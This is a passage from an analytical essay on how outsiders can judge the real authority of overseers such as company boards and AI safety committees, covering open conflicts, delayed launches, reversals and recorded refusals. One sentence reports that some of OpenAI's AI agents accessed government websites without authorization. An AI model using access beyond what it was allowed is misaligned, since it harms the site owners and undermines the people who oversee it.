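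The absence of open conflict is weak evidence of an overseer's strength, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 strong overseers and 100 weak ones. In a given period, leaders defy 10 of the strong overseers, and 9 of those resist openly. Leaders defy 60 of the weak ones, and 6 of those resist openly. There is then no open conflict for 91 of the strong overseers and 94 of the weak ones.

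| What happens | Strong overseers | Weak overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership doesn't defy the overseer | 90 | 40 |
| Leadership defies it, and it lets the matter pass | 1 | 54 |
| Leadership defies it, and it resists openly | 9 | 6 |

An outsider sees only the conflicts in the last row, 9 in one group and 6 in the other. The remaining 91 strong overseers and 94 weak ones look equally quiet. If an overseer picked at random had a 50 percent chance of being strong, learning that it had no conflict would lower the chance to 49 percent. Learning that it did have one would raise the chance only to 60, before anyone knew who had won. (The earlier example about winners and losers started at that point, with the conflict already under way.)

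The result doesn't depend on these exact numbers. If the weak overseers resisted 30 percent of the time, 18 of them would have a conflict, and an overseer's silence would raise the chance that it is strong from 50 to 53 percent. The result would change if leaders often defied strong overseers too, because few strong overseers would then stay quiet.

The quiet groups differ greatly internally, however. Of the 55 overseers that let defiance pass, 54 are weak, so someone with access to the internal records could learn far more from one ignored objection than from years without public conflict. The launch of ChatGPT without the board's knowledge and Microsoft's unapproved testing of GPT-4 in India may be examples of a board letting defiance pass. Neither led to a public protest at the time, but real boards don't always resist right away. The directors seem to have added these incidents to a longer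 list, which they acted on in November 2023.

### Smaller disagreements

Smaller disagreements are more common and less damaging than open conflicts, so they could provide some of the evidence that open conflicts don't, but they are also easier to stage.

One kind of case is a delayed launch. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company's researchers had raised the concerns, so the staff evidently had some influence. Beaumont described a delay, but CBS News (2026), in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. The difference matters a lot for judging how much the company gave up.

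The timing was convenient for OpenAI, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and Altman was about to address the company's annual developer conference. But the company also had good reason to be cautious. The week before, it had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices and a way to find out how OpenAI had made this one. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more skeptical, saying that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see".

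A company could fake a delay by announcing a launch date it never expected to meet, or by blaming safety for a product that was late anyway. Internal records from before the announcement would help rule this out if they showed the planned date, who asked for more time, who objected, and what the company changed in the model before releasing it.

A reversed decision looks more convincing because leadership has already taken a position. How convincing it is depends on how hard leadership fought for that position, since a leader can open with a demand he doesn't care about and then drop it. The US government fought Korman's order for two months and filed an appeal before it gave up the age limit on the single pill, so it plainly minded losing. Facebook lost little by backing down over Trump's penalty. A reversal should also last. Trump has not succeeded in removing Cook, but he has already started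 trying again.

Recorded refusals with reasons are probably the most useful of the three, because readers can check the reasons. Meta's reply on Hun Sen let readers see which of its arguments were serious. Hamburg's statement showed that the FDA had not changed its mind, and in 2004 three FDA officials left their names off a letter they disagreed with. But a recorded reason may not be the real one, as the FDA's letter refusing the petition showed.

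Both sides can exploit such a record. Leadership can openly refuse a few minor proposals to seem frank, and label its major refusals "implementing in part". An overseer can make extravagant demands to look tough when leadership rejects them. It can also wait to dissent until it is safe to do so, as independent directors in China tend to do in their last weeks on a board. A refusal is better evidence if its author had something to lose by writing it and wrote it before knowing how the dispute would end.

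Many small disagreements can't replace one large conflict as a test of authority, because leadership may yield a hundred times on things that hardly matter to it. It helps to rank disagreements by how much they mattered to leadership, then find the largest concession it made and the smallest one it refused. Meta has yielded on individual posts, including a prime minister's video, but it refused even to publicly mark the accounts that get extra review, which suggests that the Board's authority doesn't extend far beyond single posts. For OpenAI's safety committee, the two delays would give a minimum for its authority if anyone published what the company lost by them. The figures should come from budgets and launch schedules drawn up beforehand, since a company that has just made a concession has good reason to exaggerate its loss.
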